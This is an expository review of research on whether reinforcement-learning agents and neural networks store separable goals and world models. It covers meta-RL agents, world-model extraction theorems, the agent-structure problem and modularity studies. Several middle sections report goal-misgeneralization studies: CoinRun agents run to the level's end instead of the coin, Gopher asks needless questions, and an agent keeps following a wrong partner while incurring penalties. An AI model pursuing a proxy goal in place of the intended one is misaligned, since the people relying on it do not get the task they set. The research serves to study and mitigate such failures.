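*Efficient Off-Policy Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Context Variables* (Rakelly, Zhou et al., 2019) presents PEARL, an agent that uses one network to infer its task and another to act. The first network turns the agent's experience into a probability distribution over a short list of numbers, z. The agent draws one z, follows the policy π(a | s, z) for an episode, and then updates the distribution. In a test with hidden goals on a semicircle, PEARL began to adapt after about five attempts on average. A version that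 inferred a single z instead of a distribution could not solve the task.

The variable z is a distinct state by design, but what it encodes depends on the training objective. Rakelly and colleagues note that it may encode the environment, the best behavior or the value function. Training it to predict values worked best. Values depend on both the goal and the routes to it, so the most successful z probably didn't represent the goal separately from the agent's map of the environment.

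VariBAD gives the policy the whole belief instead of one sample from it. During training, a decoder network predicts past and future rewards and states from the belief. Zintgraf and colleagues used the decoder to inspect the belief of an agent searching a five-by-five grid for a hidden goal. The predicted chance of reward fell to zero in each cell the agent had visited, and the agent went on to search the others. Once it found the goal, its uncertainty almost vanished. On simulated running robots, VariBAD adapted within the first episode, while PEARL did well only from the third.

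The decoder's predictions are good evidence that the belief contains the goal's location, because they cover cells the agent never entered, which a stored route would not. But the agent does not use the decoder to act, so the policy may rely on other information in the belief.

DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team (2023), in *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, reversed the problem by giving their agent, AdA, its goal and having it discover how the world works. They added rules to XLand under which, for example, a yellow sphere and a black cube vanish when they come close together and a new object appears. The game can hide some or all of a rule. AdA keeps its memory over several trials of 10 to 40 seconds, each starting from the same layout. Its score in the last trial rose with the number of trials on more than 80% of 1,000 held-out tasks. On 30 hand-designed tasks, it improved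 about as quickly as human players. In one of these, it tried combinations of objects until it found one that worked, then gathered the right objects more efficiently in later trials.

AdA's memory must contain something about the rules, and its goal arrives separately, which resembles the division between goal and world model in a planner. But because the goal stayed the same from trial to trial, the agent could have improved by refining one successful sequence of actions. Showing that it had learned rules it could use for any goal would require changing its goal after it had discovered them. The nearest evidence is discouraging. When the earlier XLand agent received a new goal partway through an episode, it did no better than one with a wiped memory.

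### In-context reinforcement learning

Researchers now often call this kind of adaptation in-context reinforcement learning. *Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes it as a policy π(a | s, H) whose performance improves as its history H grows while its weights stay fixed. One hypothesis is that the network implements a learning algorithm in its ordinary computation. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a review of the field from early methods to AdA, describes RL² in much the same way, with fast learning taking place in the agent's memory.

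*Vintix II* (2026) tested one model on 46 held-out tasks in ten domains. Given a few expert demonstrations of each task, the model reached 102% of the demonstrator's performance in a driving simulator, 100% in a set of control problems, and 78% and 92% in two simulators of building energy use. However, a model that sees demonstrations can succeed by imitating them, without working out their purpose. The same model was also tested on all 46 tasks starting with an empty history, which is a stricter test of inference.

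A model may also infer the wrong task when its evidence fits two. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) gave the language model Gopher ten worked examples of evaluating expressions such as x + y − 3, in which the computer asks the user for each unknown value and then answers. Every example had exactly two unknowns. Given 6 + 2, the model asked "What's 6?" before answering. The examples fit "ask for the unknown values" and "ask at least one question first" equally well, so by Bayes' rule they don't change the relative probabilities of the two tasks, and the model's prior determines which one it infers.

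### A goal or a remembered route?

Another experiment in the same paper shows how simpler behavior can be mistaken for task inference. An agent in a 3D world had to visit colored spheres in an order that changed every episode. In training, a partner that knew the order visited them correctly, and the agent learned to get the order right, usually on its first try. The researchers then replaced the partner with one that visited the spheres in a wrong order. The agent kept following it and accumulating penalties, even though it received its past reward as an input. An agent inferring the order would have stopped at the first penalty and begun to explore.

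A related test would change the layout after an agent has inferred its task. Suppose an agent in the four rooms can see the whole grid and has just learned that a red ball at the northeast center gives a reward. The experimenter moves the ball to the southwest center before the next episode. An agent that stored the object goes to the southwest center, and one that stored the place goes to the northeast center. In a separate run, the ball stays where it was and bricks block the doorway between the northwest and northeast rooms. An agent that stored only its route walks into the bricks, while one that stored the place or the object takes the longer route. Both runs are revaluation tests, like those done on rats.

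The mazes in RL² and the layouts in AdA stayed the same between attempts, so those experiments could not distinguish between the three possibilities. An agent trained that way has good reason to expect the reward where it last was. If it went back there after the reward moved, that would show what kind of goal it had learned to infer, not that it lacked one.

### Moving the coin

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) ran this kind of test on an agent whose goal had been fixed by training. The agent played CoinRun, a video game in which it starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. They trained it on 100,000 computer-generated levels, always with the coin at the right end, next to a wall. When they put the coin in random places, the agent still avoided the hazards but generally ignored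 the coin and ran to the end of the level.

The researchers call this goal misgeneralization, because the agent's capabilities carried over to the new levels but its goal did not. "Reach the coin" and "go to the end" had earned the same reward in every training level, so training could not distinguish between the two goals. When the researchers placed the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels, the agent went for the coin much more often. Even the agent trained without such levels missed the coin less often than a policy that could not see it, so it was not completely indifferent to the coin.

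An agent trained in mazes where the cheese was always in the top right corner went to that corner even when the cheese was elsewhere. This is better evidence of a stored place than CoinRun, because every maze was different and no fixed sequence of turns would have worked. An agent trained to find a yellow diagonal line chose a yellow gem over a red diagonal line 89% of the time. An agent trained to open chests with keys, in mazes with twice as many chests as keys, kept collecting keys it did not need when keys were plentiful.

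### Is "go right" a goal?

To test whether the CoinRun agent had learned to approach the tall wall next to the coin, Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times, and each time it passed through and kept going right, so the wall was not its destination. The critic, the part of the network that learns a value function, gave the highest values to positions just before the wall, and the presence of a coin made no noticeable difference. The agent had therefore learned two different substitutes for the coin, one in the part that acts and another in the part that evaluates, which makes it harder to say that it stored a single goal.

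The permeable wall rules out one cue, but "keep moving right and avoid hazards" could itself be a habit. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (Hadshar, 2023) raises this objection to all such examples. They show only behavior, so the system may be following a wrong heuristic without having learned a goal. The definition Shah and colleagues use avoids this problem because it requires only that the system could do the intended task and instead behaves as if it had a different one, whether or not it represents a goal internally.

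Langosco and colleagues propose a formal way to tell a goal from a habit. It compares two explanations of a path τ:

p_agent(τ) = sum over rewards R of η(R) · p(τ | R)
p_device(τ) = sum over rules d of η(d) · p(τ | d)

Here η is the prior probability of each reward or rule, a reward R stands for a goal the system might be pursuing, and a rule d maps each observation directly to an action. If the system earns little reward and a goal explains its behavior better than a rule does, it counts as goal misgeneralization. The experiment used scripted paths in a grid. For paths that went straight to the goal's old location, the probability that an agent had produced them was over 99.9%. For paths that wandered at random until they met a memorized route, it was about 7%. But the rules could respond only to the type of cell directly ahead, and a richer set of rules might explain the old-location paths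 as well as a goal does.

CoinRun is therefore weak evidence for a separable goal. The agent kept its skill while pursuing the wrong goal in the test levels, but this does not show that it stored the two separately. Its goal had not changed since training, and it behaved as before; only the coin had moved. A single policy that mixed running, jumping and heading right in the same weights would have behaved identically. Looking inside such networks, as researchers have done with one that solves mazes, can provide more direct evidence.

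### Which goal training leaves behind

Later experiments measured how much training data it takes to teach the intended goal. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, built grid mazes in which the cheese was usually in one corner. Agents trained on randomly drawn mazes went to the corner instead of the cheese unless the cheese was elsewhere in about 10% of the mazes. In a version where the cheese usually sat on a dish, agents learned to go to the cheese when it was off the dish in only 1% of the mazes.

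Their explanation is that an agent that goes to the corner and ignores the cheese loses reward only in mazes where the cheese is somewhere else. If returns lie between 0 and 1 and those mazes make up 1% of the total, its average return is at most 0.01 below the best possible, and imperfect training may never close a gap that small. They therefore trained agents on the mazes with the most regret, the difference between the best possible return and the agent's own. These agents learned to go to the cheese when it was away from the corner in 1% of mazes. The strongest version, which calculated the best return exactly, worked even when only one maze in 100,000 was like this. But regret is hard to estimate, and in a game with keys and chests, one method that used estimates did worse than random sampling.

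Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, asked whether agents show consistent preferences when they face choices they never trained on. They trained 108 agents to find an object of a particular shape and color in mazes that each contained only one object. Some agents trained on one target object and others on two in succession. They then tested every agent on all 276 pairs of 24 objects, including shapes and colors absent from training. They gave each object a score and modeled the chance of choosing A over B as σ(score(A) − score(B)), where σ converts the difference into a probability. Scores fitted to some pairs correctly predicted the preferred object in 89.7% of the others.

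This is more than we would expect from a collection of separate habits, but the score could just as easily reflect how strongly the network responds to an object's appearance as how much the agent's goals favor it. Shape generally mattered more than color, whereas color mattered more for the agent that chose the yellow gem.

Agents trained on one object and then a second still valued features of the first, even features the second lacked. So training an agent on a new goal may leave parts of the old one in place, and these can still influence its choices in situations the new training never covered.

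## What success across many goals proves mathematically

The evidence so far comes from tests of particular agents, and another agent might pass the same tests in a different way. Richens and colleagues proved a result about every agent of a certain competence, whatever its design or training. If an agent is reliable enough across many multi-step goals, anyone who can give it goals and watch its choices can work out the transition probabilities of its environment. This proves that the environment's dynamics can be recovered from the agent's behavior, but not that the agent has a separable goal.

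### The assumptions and the bound

The theorem assumes a world with finitely many states and at least two actions, where every state is reachable from every other and the transition probabilities never change. The agent sees the whole state, and its policy is deterministic, so the same history and goal always produce the same action.

The goals are formulas in linear temporal logic, built from subgoals such as reaching a certain state or taking a certain action there, either now, on the next step, or eventually. A goal can put subgoals in a sequence, and its depth is the number of subgoals in that sequence. It can also join several sequences with "or", so that completing any one is enough.

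The theorem allows a failure rate δ. For every goal of depth n or less, the agent's chance of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance. If the best possible agent would succeed 80% of the time and δ is 0.25, this agent must succeed at least 60% of the time.

Under these assumptions, the agent's choices determine an estimate P̂ of each transition probability P, with

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

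For P = 0.5, δ = 0 and n = 51, the error is at most √(0.5 / 50) = 0.1. For n = 2, the bound is √0.5 ≈ 0.71, which is useless because any guess between 0 and 1 is within 0.5 of P. Longer goals can make up for poor reliability. With δ = 0.9, the agent may do only a tenth as well as the best possible agent, but the error is still at most 0.1 if n = 501.

If P is 0 or 1, the bound is 0. Every move in the simplified four rooms has only one possible outcome, so a qualifying agent's choices there would reveal every wall exactly. Rare events are harder to recover. For P = 0.01, δ = 0 and n = 51, the error can be about 0.02, twice P, so the agent may behave as if the event never happened.

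### Reading probabilities from choices

The proof gives the agent either-or goals. Suppose one tile in the four rooms is slippery, so that a step east from it succeeds with probability 0.7 and otherwise leaves the agent where it was. The experimenter sets this goal:

- start with a move up, then try the slippery step ten times and succeed at most k times; or
- start with a move down, then try the slippery step ten times and succeed more than k times.

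The first move commits the agent to one alternative. After that, it can always walk back to the tile for another attempt, but it can't influence how many attempts succeed. It therefore does best by choosing the more likely alternative.

| k | Chance of at most k successes | Chance of more than k | Better first move |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 0.15 | 0.85 | down |
| 6 | 0.35 | 0.65 | down |
| 7 | 0.62 | 0.38 | up |
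| 8 | 0.85 | 0.15 | up |

As k rises, the best possible agent switches from "down" to "up" at k = 7, which gives an estimate of 7/10, or 0.7. In general, the switch comes at the median number of successes, which is always within one of the average.

An agent with a failure rate δ above zero may switch early or late. If δ is 0.5, it may choose an alternative that is at least half as likely as the other, so it could switch at 6, 7 or 8, giving an estimate between 0.6 and 0.8. It can't switch at 5, because the alternative it would switch to has a probability of 0.15, which is less than half of the other's 0.85.

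Each attempt uses two subgoals, one for taking the step and one for its outcome, and the first move adds another. Ten attempts therefore make a goal of depth 21, and the depth of 51 in the earlier example allows 25 attempts. Repeating the procedure for every combination of state, action and next state recovers the whole transition function. The proof requires the agent to be competent at only about n either-or goals for each combination, not at every possible goal. These goals can be very complicated, though. With 25 attempts, a single goal joins all 2²⁵ (about 34 million) possible orders of success and failure with "or".

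### Agents with one-step goals

Richens and colleagues also proved that an agent needs no such model if its goals concern only the next state. An optimal agent of this kind must know which action is most likely to lead to a given set of next states, but not how likely it is. For example, if a step down reaches the cell above with probability 0.1, the agent should step up whether a step up reaches it with probability 0.9 or 0.2. In the proof, all actions have the same effect, so every choice is optimal and each transition probability can take any value from 0 to 1. Even optimal one-step choices therefore put no limits on any single transition probability.

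The main theorem therefore depends on the multi-step goals. Repeated attempts turn a small difference in probability into a different best choice, and an agent can't keep choosing well without information about the size of that difference.

### Testing the extraction

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of their method in a randomly generated world with 20 states and 5 actions. Each action in each state had at most five possible outcomes. Their agents acted at random for 500 to 10,000 steps, estimated the transition probabilities from the results, and used those estimates to plan. The extraction method used only the agents' choices. The table shows its average error over ten agents for each length of training.

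| Depth of goals | 500 steps | 2,000 steps | 5,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 0.171 | 0.111 | 0.082 | 0.066 |
| 100 | 0.156 | 0.074 | 0.046 | 0.032 |
| 600 | 0.155 | 0.072 | 0.044 | 0.031 |

Every agent failed completely on some goals, so none met the theorem's conditions. Even so, the error fell as agents became competent at deeper goals, at about the rate the theorem would give. Beyond depth 100, deeper questions hardly reduced the error, presumably because they only measured the agents' mistaken estimates more precisely.

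The results are weaker than they look because the probabilities of the 20 next states sum to 1 and so average 0.05, which means that guessing 0 for every transition would give an average error of only 0.05. At depth 100, the method beat that guess only for agents trained for 5,000 steps or more. The agents were also built with a world model. The experiment therefore shows that the method can recover a model known to be there, but it doesn't test whether an agent trained without a world model would contain one.

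Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, proved that a low average failure rate over the either-or goals is enough. With one choice of the constants in the proof, the average error after N attempts is at most about

1.73/√N + 1.5 · δ_average

plus a term that shrinks like 1/N. An agent can therefore fail badly on a few questions and still reveal most of its world.

### Chance and partial observation

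Real agents often choose at random and see only part of their surroundings. Cifuentes (2026) extended the theorem to both cases in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*.

For agents whose choices can be random, the failure rate must be below one half, because an agent that tosses a coin between the two alternatives always gets at least half the best possible success rate, and its choices reveal nothing about the world. When the failure rate is below one half, the experimenter looks for the value of k at which the agent's more probable first move changes. The guarantee is weaker than for deterministic agents. For P = 0.5, δ = 0 and n = 51, the maximum error rises from 0.1 to about 0.18.

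Surprisingly, the result extends to partial observation even if all states look identical to the agent. There is no time limit, so an agent that wanders at random will eventually visit the slippery tile and step east as often as the goal requires, perhaps without ever knowing it. Only the first move matters, and choosing it well requires information about the probability 0.7 but no ability to navigate.

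The result depends on stating the goals in terms of the true states. If the goals concern only what the agent observes, and every state looks the same to it, the best policy doesn't depend on the transition probabilities, so nobody can recover them from it. Cifuentes also notes that the result might fail if the agent lost something by taking longer.

He also found much simpler goals that work for deterministic agents. Instead of 34 million sequences, each goal offers only two, such as "succeed r times in a row" and "fail s times in a row". The agent's choice shows which is more likely, and varying r and s narrows down the probability. For agents with a failure rate below one half, the error shrinks with depth in proportion to (log n)/n, which is faster than in the original bound.

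Nayebi dealt with partial observation by asking the agent to predict what it will observe. The agent bets on whether a certain observation will follow a certain series of actions. A single even bet doesn't reveal its probability, because an agent should bet "yes" whether the chance is 0.6 or 0.9. If the agent instead chooses between the event and a lottery with known odds, and the experimenter repeats this with K different lotteries, the average squared error is at most

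2 · δ_average + 1/(4K²)

With ten lotteries and perfect choices, this is 0.0025, a typical error of 0.05.

The same reasoning gives a result about memory. If two histories end in the same observation but call for opposite confident bets, an agent that stores them identically must do badly on at least one. For example, if the four room centers look alike, the agent has to remember which one it walked to. Nayebi extends this to groups of tests and calls the result informational modularity, but the result requires only that memory keep the distinctions each group needs. A single memory without separate parts could keep them all, so we need experiments to find out whether trained networks use separate parts.

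### Competence in pieces

The original theorem requires the same failure rate on every goal up to depth n. *World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu et al., 2026) proves that if a policy isn't optimal and depends only on the current state and the goal, then for any failure rate below 1 there is some goal, perhaps a very deep one, on which the policy does worse than that rate allows. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which concerns a fixed depth, but it makes a uniform guarantee hard to justify for agents in large worlds.

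They therefore certify one transition at a time, using goals whose difficulty depends only on that transition. Where the agent is competent, the error is at most

1 / (2(n + 1)(1 − 2δ)) + δP(1 − P) / (1 − 2δ)

for δ below one half. The first term shrinks like 1/n instead of 1/√n. In one comparison at n = 100, this gave a maximum error of 0.67%, against 5.31% from the earlier theorem.

The certification step needs the true transition probability, or a good independent estimate of it, so the method confirms knowledge the experimenter already has. Lu and colleagues also proved that behavior alone can mislead an experimenter. If an agent does badly on a set of goals, there is a false world in which the same policy would do well on them, and the experimenter could conclude that the agent had a good model of that world.

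A maze with 625 cells had a key and a door at certified transitions, and a pen and some paper at transitions that had failed certification. An agent that planned with its own learned model reached the key and the door by near-optimal routes, but often got stuck in loops when sent to the pen and paper. It planned the same way in both tasks, but its model was more accurate in some places than in others.

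### New goals and new environments

The main theorem applies to a single, unchanging environment. Richens and Everitt proved in 2024 that an agent that can adapt to enough changes in its environment must have learned a causal model, which describes which variables affect which. Together, the two results imply that adapting to new environments requires strictly more knowledge than adapting to new goals.

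Suppose a lamp lights and a bell rings at the same moment whenever the agent enters a certain room. The transition probabilities are the same whether the bell triggers the lamp or the lamp triggers the bell, so the agent can pursue any goal involving the two without knowing which triggers which. But if somebody removes the bell, an agent that wants light needs to know whether the lamp will still come on.

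The information in the original theorem is partly causal because it includes the effects of each action. Nayebi shows that this information generally doesn't include what would have happened on the same occasion if the agent had acted differently.

*What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) considers agents that succeed across a family of environments without being told which one they are in. Such an agent can rely only on its own experience, so its memory must contain whatever it has worked out about the environment. In the four-rooms example, it would have to notice the bricked doorway and remember it, which the theorem for a fixed world doesn't require.

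### What the theorem leaves open

Planning takes a world model and a goal and produces a policy. Inverse reinforcement learning takes a policy and a world model and produces a goal. The extraction method takes a policy and a goal and produces a world model. The experimenter supplies the goal at every query, so the proof doesn't show where the agent stores the goal, or whether the agent still stores it after the first step of computation.

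The proof also does not show that the agent plans with its information about the world. The extraction would work perfectly on a table that stores the right moves for every either-or goal, just as one can recover the walls from the big four-rooms table.

Recovering the same probabilities from two different families of goals could provide a little more evidence about an agent's structure. Richens and colleagues point out that if an agent acts nearly optimally by the standards of its own internal model, the extraction recovers that model, including its mistakes. A planner that uses one wrong model for every goal should therefore give the same wrong probabilities both times, while a table with independent errors in each column should not. Matching errors would suggest that the agent uses shared information for different goals, but a table copied from a planner with a wrong model would also produce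 them.

### Does agent-like behavior imply agent-like structure?

This is one case of a more general question, which Scott Garrabrant posed on the online forum LessWrong in 2019. The forum's page *Agent-Structure Problem* defines it as whether systems that behave like agents must have an agent-like internal structure, usually one that involves search. A natural reading of "agent-like structure" is a world model, a goal, and a search for actions that the model predicts will achieve the goal. The four-rooms planner has this structure.

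Garrabrant's conjecture holds that if a program behaves like an agent, there must be agent-like structure in the program, in the history that produced it, or in the process that brought it to our attention. A lookup table therefore need not be a counterexample. The big four-rooms table satisfies the conjecture because its builder ran a planner to fill it. Almost any trained network would also satisfy it, because training is itself a search for policies that score well. The conjecture could therefore be true without implying anything about whether a particular network has a goal that someone could replace.

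*Ruling Out Lookup Tables*, a post on the same forum, replies to the counterexample with an argument about size. A program that computes a function has a fixed length however many inputs somebody tests, while a table needs an entry for every input. If there are N entries, counting inputs and outputs separately, and entry i occurs nᵢ times, the shortest possible table has a length in bits of

sum over i of nᵢ · log₂(N / nᵢ)

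A program that gives the right output for every tested input can't be a lookup table if it is shorter than the shortest table that could store those inputs and outputs. *Ruling Out Lookup Tables* assumes that the experimenter knows the program's length and that a table stores every input and output explicitly, though possibly in compressed form.

For the 10,816 pairs of start and goal in the four rooms, the formula gives about 190,000 bits, or 24 kilobytes. This figure depends heavily on the second assumption. A table that lists its moves in a fixed order doesn't have to store the inputs, because the program can calculate where to look. Each move then takes about two bits, so the whole table fits in less than three kilobytes. At that size, we might not be able to tell it from a planner by program length.

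The argument is much stronger in large worlds. For a grid of 10,000 cells, the ordered table holds 100 million moves and takes up about 25 megabytes, while a map with one bit for each side of each cell takes up 5 kilobytes. But a network with billions of parameters has room for far larger tables, so an experimenter would need a very large number of tests to rule them out by size.

Showing that a program isn't a table also doesn't show that it is a planner. The column-then-row rule is shorter than either a table or a planner, and it contains no map. Many programs are mixtures that do a small calculation and then look up the result. One commenter on the post argued that the important question is which algorithm a program uses, not whether it is a table.

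Alex Altair proposed a formal version of the problem in 2024. It starts with a set of possible environments and a set of possible policies, and scores every policy by how well it does across all the environments. It then discards policies that score too low or whose programs are too long. The hope is that the remaining policies must have agent-like structure, in the sense that

structure(policy) ≥ 1 − ε(running time, shortfall from the ideal score, program length)

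where ε shrinks toward zero as the running time grows and the shortfall shrinks. The structure score is 1 for an ideal agent and might be 0 for a lookup table.

This is a plan for a theorem, since nobody has defined the structure score. The choice of environments also matters, because if they are all mazes without loops, a policy that follows the left wall always finds the exit without a model or search. The program length must be large enough to fit at least one real agent, or the filter will leave nothing that performs well.

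One modest theorem of this type has been proved. It uses an infinite sequence of finite worlds, each containing the one before, and adds up a policy's probabilities of success over all starting states and goals in each world. A policy counts as more robust if this total grows faster as the worlds grow. The theorem assumes that every policy is a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of internal states. The automaton reads the history, the start and the goal one symbol at a time, and the state it ends in determines the action.

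A lookup table in this setting has finitely many entries and one default action for everything else. Once the world is large enough, the table uses the default for nearly every combination of start and goal, so its total grows no faster than that of an agent that always takes the default action. A policy whose total grows faster than that of every one-action agent therefore can't be a table. It must take each of at least two actions on infinitely many inputs. A machine with finitely many internal states can do this only by revisiting states, so it must contain at least two different loops that lead to different actions.

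These loops show from behavior alone that the policy responds to patterns in its inputs instead of storing each case. They do not show that the policy contains a map or a goal. The column-then-row rule could pass this test in an ever-growing grid of rooms with aligned doorways, because it only needs to compare the agent's position with the goal's.

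## Whether networks that generalize compositionally are modular inside

People often infer a network's internal structure from its success on new combinations. If a robot has practiced putting apples on plates and lemons in bowls, and then puts a lemon on a plate, its network seems to have one part for lemons and another for plates. A module is a part that does one piece of the task and can be removed or changed without breaking the others. A network with one module for its goal and another for its map would have a separable goal.

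It is easy to confuse the claim that a network made of the right modules will handle new combinations with the claim that any network that does so must contain modules, but either could be true without the other.

Russin, Williams and colleagues (2024), in *From Frege to ChatGPT*, describe an example from the philosopher Gareth Evans. A tiny language has ten names and ten predicates, which make 100 sentences. One speaker knows the 20 words and a rule for joining them, and another has memorized 100 separate meanings. Nobody could tell the two apart by testing them on those sentences. Evans proposed teaching a speaker a new name in a single sentence, then checking whether the speaker understands it with the other nine predicates. Like the test of "not" with an unfamiliar object, this can rule out a memorized list. To find out whether the speaker's knowledge has separate parts, someone would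 have to look inside the speaker, which is easier when the speaker is a network.

### Searching trained networks for modules

In *Break It Down*, Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023) examined networks trained on odd-one-out puzzles. In each puzzle, three of four images follow a rule, such as "one shape is inside the other and touches it". A network could detect "inside" and "contact" separately and combine the results, or it could learn one template for the whole arrangement.

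The researchers froze a trained network and then trained a mask, which keeps some of its weights and sets the rest to zero, until the surviving subnetwork could solve puzzles that depended only on "inside". A penalty for every weight kept pushed the subnetwork to be small. They then checked whether the subnetwork did better when the odd image broke the "inside" part of the rule than when it broke the "contact" part. They also deleted the subnetwork from the full network and checked whether the remainder did worse on "inside" than on "contact". If the network used a single template, neither test should show a difference.

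They did this for pairs drawn from three visual properties (inside, contact and the number of shapes) in two image networks, and for two kinds of grammatical agreement in BERT-Small, a small language model. That gave 16 combinations of network, rule and part. The subnetwork significantly favored its own part of the rule in all 16, but deleting it had a significant selective effect in only eight. In the ResNet50 image network trained on number and contact, for example, "contact" occupied a small, removable subnetwork, while "number" was spread more widely.

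A positive result needs a control, because choosing which weights to keep is a kind of training and might create a module that the network never used. Three of Lepori and colleagues' six ResNet50 results were no different from those for randomly initialized networks. They also chose the mask settings that gave the largest separation on a validation set, which favors finding modules. The clearest image result came from ResNet50 trained on "inside" and "number", where both parts passed both tests and differed from the random networks. Pretraining made the language model's subnetworks more consistently separate but had no similar effect for images.

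So ordinary training can produce partly separate modules that nobody designed. The study doesn't connect them to generalization, because it tested no held-out combinations. An earlier study by Csordás and colleagues, which Lepori and colleagues discuss, suggests that modules don't always come with compositional generalization. It found separate subnetworks for addition and multiplication in one network. But on compositional datasets, a subnetwork that solved one portion of the data often failed on another, so the networks did not reuse their parts freely.

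### Parts that several tasks share

Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo (2024), in *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs*, did find reuse across tasks. They trained recurrent networks on 15 tasks like those neuroscientists give animals. In one, the network receives a direction, remembers it, and then responds in that direction. In an "anti" version, it responds in the opposite direction. A separate input indicates the current task.

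The researchers looked for fixed points, which are patterns of activity that stay the same as long as the inputs do. Networks remembered a direction using a ring of fixed points, one for each direction, and several tasks used the same ring. Networks almost ten times as large still shared fixed points across tasks, so the sharing was not just due to limited space. Silencing one cluster of units damaged only the tasks with a delayed response, and silencing another mainly affected the "anti" tasks.

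These clusters were easy to find because the units could only have positive activity. Networks whose units could also have negative activity contained similar clusters, but each was a set of directions in the network's overall activity that did not line up with particular units, so a unit-by-unit search would have missed them. Failure to find modules is therefore weak evidence that a network has none, unless the search covers the form they might take.

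Sharing a part between tasks also doesn't stop the network's memory from depending on the task. In a network trained on the ordinary and "anti" memory tasks, position on the ring corresponded to the response direction, not the stimulus direction. The network had already applied its instruction before the memory period began. If the instruction changed during that period, the network might no longer have the stimulus direction to reinterpret.

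Driscoll and colleagues' networks learned new tasks quickly by reusing these parts, but they still needed training, because the input for an unfamiliar task is an arbitrary code. Riveland and Pouget (2024), in *Natural language instructions induce compositional generalization in networks of neurons*, replaced the code with written instructions, which a pretrained language model converted into numbers. They trained recurrent networks on 45 of 50 tasks and tested them on the other five, rotating which tasks they held out. The table gives the percentage of correct responses on the first attempt, both averaged over all held-out tasks and for one task that required choosing the weaker of two stimuli from one sense while ignoring stimuli from another.

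| What identifies the task | All held-out tasks | Weaker stimulus, one sense |
| --- | --- | --- |
| An arbitrary code | 39 | 22 |
| Instruction, through GPT-2 XL | 68 | 6 |
| Instruction, through the large version of SBERT | 83 | 82 |
| A hand-made code listing the task's components | 88 | 92 |

SBERT is a smaller model than GPT-2 XL, with extra training on the meaning of whole sentences. In the network that used SBERT, switching from "choose the stronger" to "choose the weaker" shifted the activity in about the same direction for both senses, even though one of the four tasks was new. The activity for the four tasks therefore roughly formed a parallelogram, a structure that Oh and colleagues had to build into their training with analogies. The network that used GPT-2 XL had no such consistent direction.

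Riveland and Pouget trained a simple classifier to separate "stronger" from "weaker" tasks in one setting and tested it in another. Its accuracy on held-out tasks correlated with the networks' success on those tasks (r = 0.61), accounting for about 37% of the variation. This is direct, moderately strong evidence for inferring a network's structure from its behavior. But the structure consists of directions in the activity of shared units, and a correlation can't show that these directions cause the success.

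### New combinations without modules

Some targets are so simple that a network can extend them to new combinations without any modules. Suppose a robot's time for a task is a number of seconds for the object plus a number for the container. An apple on a plate takes 3 seconds, a lemon on a plate 5, and an apple in a bowl 4. A linear network receives one input for each object and one for each container, and every hidden unit mixes all of them. However tangled its hidden layer, its output is always a value for the object plus a value for the container. Once it fits the three examples, it has to predict

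time(lemon, bowl) = 5 + 4 − 3 = 6 seconds

which is correct.

Lippl and Stachenfeld (2024), in *When Does Compositional Structure Yield Compositional Generalization?*, proved a broader result for networks with fixed representations, where only the last layer learns. They assume that the similarity between two inputs depends only on how many components they share. For a pair (a, b) that occurred in training, such a network computes

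f(a, b) = f₁(a) + f₂(b) + f₁₂(a, b)

The last term lets it fit any training data. For a pair that did not occur in training, that term disappears, leaving only f₁(a) + f₂(b).

The network can get even additive targets wrong, because training finds the smallest weights that fit the data, and these spread the answer over all three terms. If the last layer has one equally strong feature for each object, each container and each pair, the smallest weights for the robot example give the lemon 5/3 and the bowl 4/3. The network then predicts 3 seconds instead of 6, because it stored part of each answer under the pair. Lippl and Stachenfeld call this a memorization leak. In this example, practice with more objects and containers would shrink the leak, since the lemon's value would help fit many examples and each pair's value only one. They also identify a shortcut bias, which comes from misleading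 correlations in the training data.

A network with three inputs can generalize in a way that looks much more like using a goal. Suppose the inputs are an instruction ("sort by shape" or "sort by color"), a shape and a color. If training covers each instruction with every shape and with every color, a network with fixed representations can in principle sort new pairings of shape and color correctly. It needs one set of values for instruction and shape and another for instruction and color, with zeros wherever the instruction makes the feature irrelevant. An experimenter would see the agent change its behavior with its goal in scenes it has never encountered, but the network would store separate answers for each goal, like the columns of the four-rooms table.

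But some tasks are impossible for these networks. Suppose A and C belong to one group, D and F belong to another, and the network has to say whether two items match. If training included none of the four pairs below, the network's scores satisfy

score(A, C) + score(D, F) = score(A, F) + score(D, C)

because both sides contain the same four values. The pairs on the left match and should score high, and those on the right don't and should score low, so the network can't get all four right. Whether an object is the one requested is also a question of matching, so goal-conditioned agents face problems of this kind. An agent that solves them for new pairs must be doing more than adding stored values.

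Ordinary networks can escape this limit because their representations change during training, though Lippl and Stachenfeld found that their theory described several deep image networks well on additive tasks. The training tasks can matter as much as the network's design. In *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, Lake and Baroni (2023) trained a network on a changing stream of compositional tasks, and it handled new combinations in a human-like way.

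### When modules help

The inference from modular structure to compositional behavior has better support, but only when the modules divide the task in the right place. *On the Specialization of Neural Modules* (Jarvis, Klein et al., 2024) studies a simplified version of gSCAN with eight objects that differ in size, shape and color, each with its own label. The network outputs some turns that depend only on the three features, plus one memorized behavior per object. Four randomly chosen objects are enough to determine the rule for the turns 91% of the time, but learning the memorized behaviors takes all eight.

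A linear network with a hidden layer and no divisions provably never learns the turns from the features alone. Gradient descent always routes some of what it learns through the labels, which are useless for a new object. Giving each kind of output its own hidden layer helps only partly. The network learns the rule in isolation only if one module connects features to turns and another connects labels to behaviors. The undivided network in the robot example succeeded because no input identified a whole pair, so it had no input it could use to memorize the pairs.

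A similar effect appeared in a nonlinear network that read three handwritten digits. The network had to output each digit and also pick the whole number from a list of 1,000. When the two outputs shared all their layers, it read digits in new images less accurately than when each output had its own layers.

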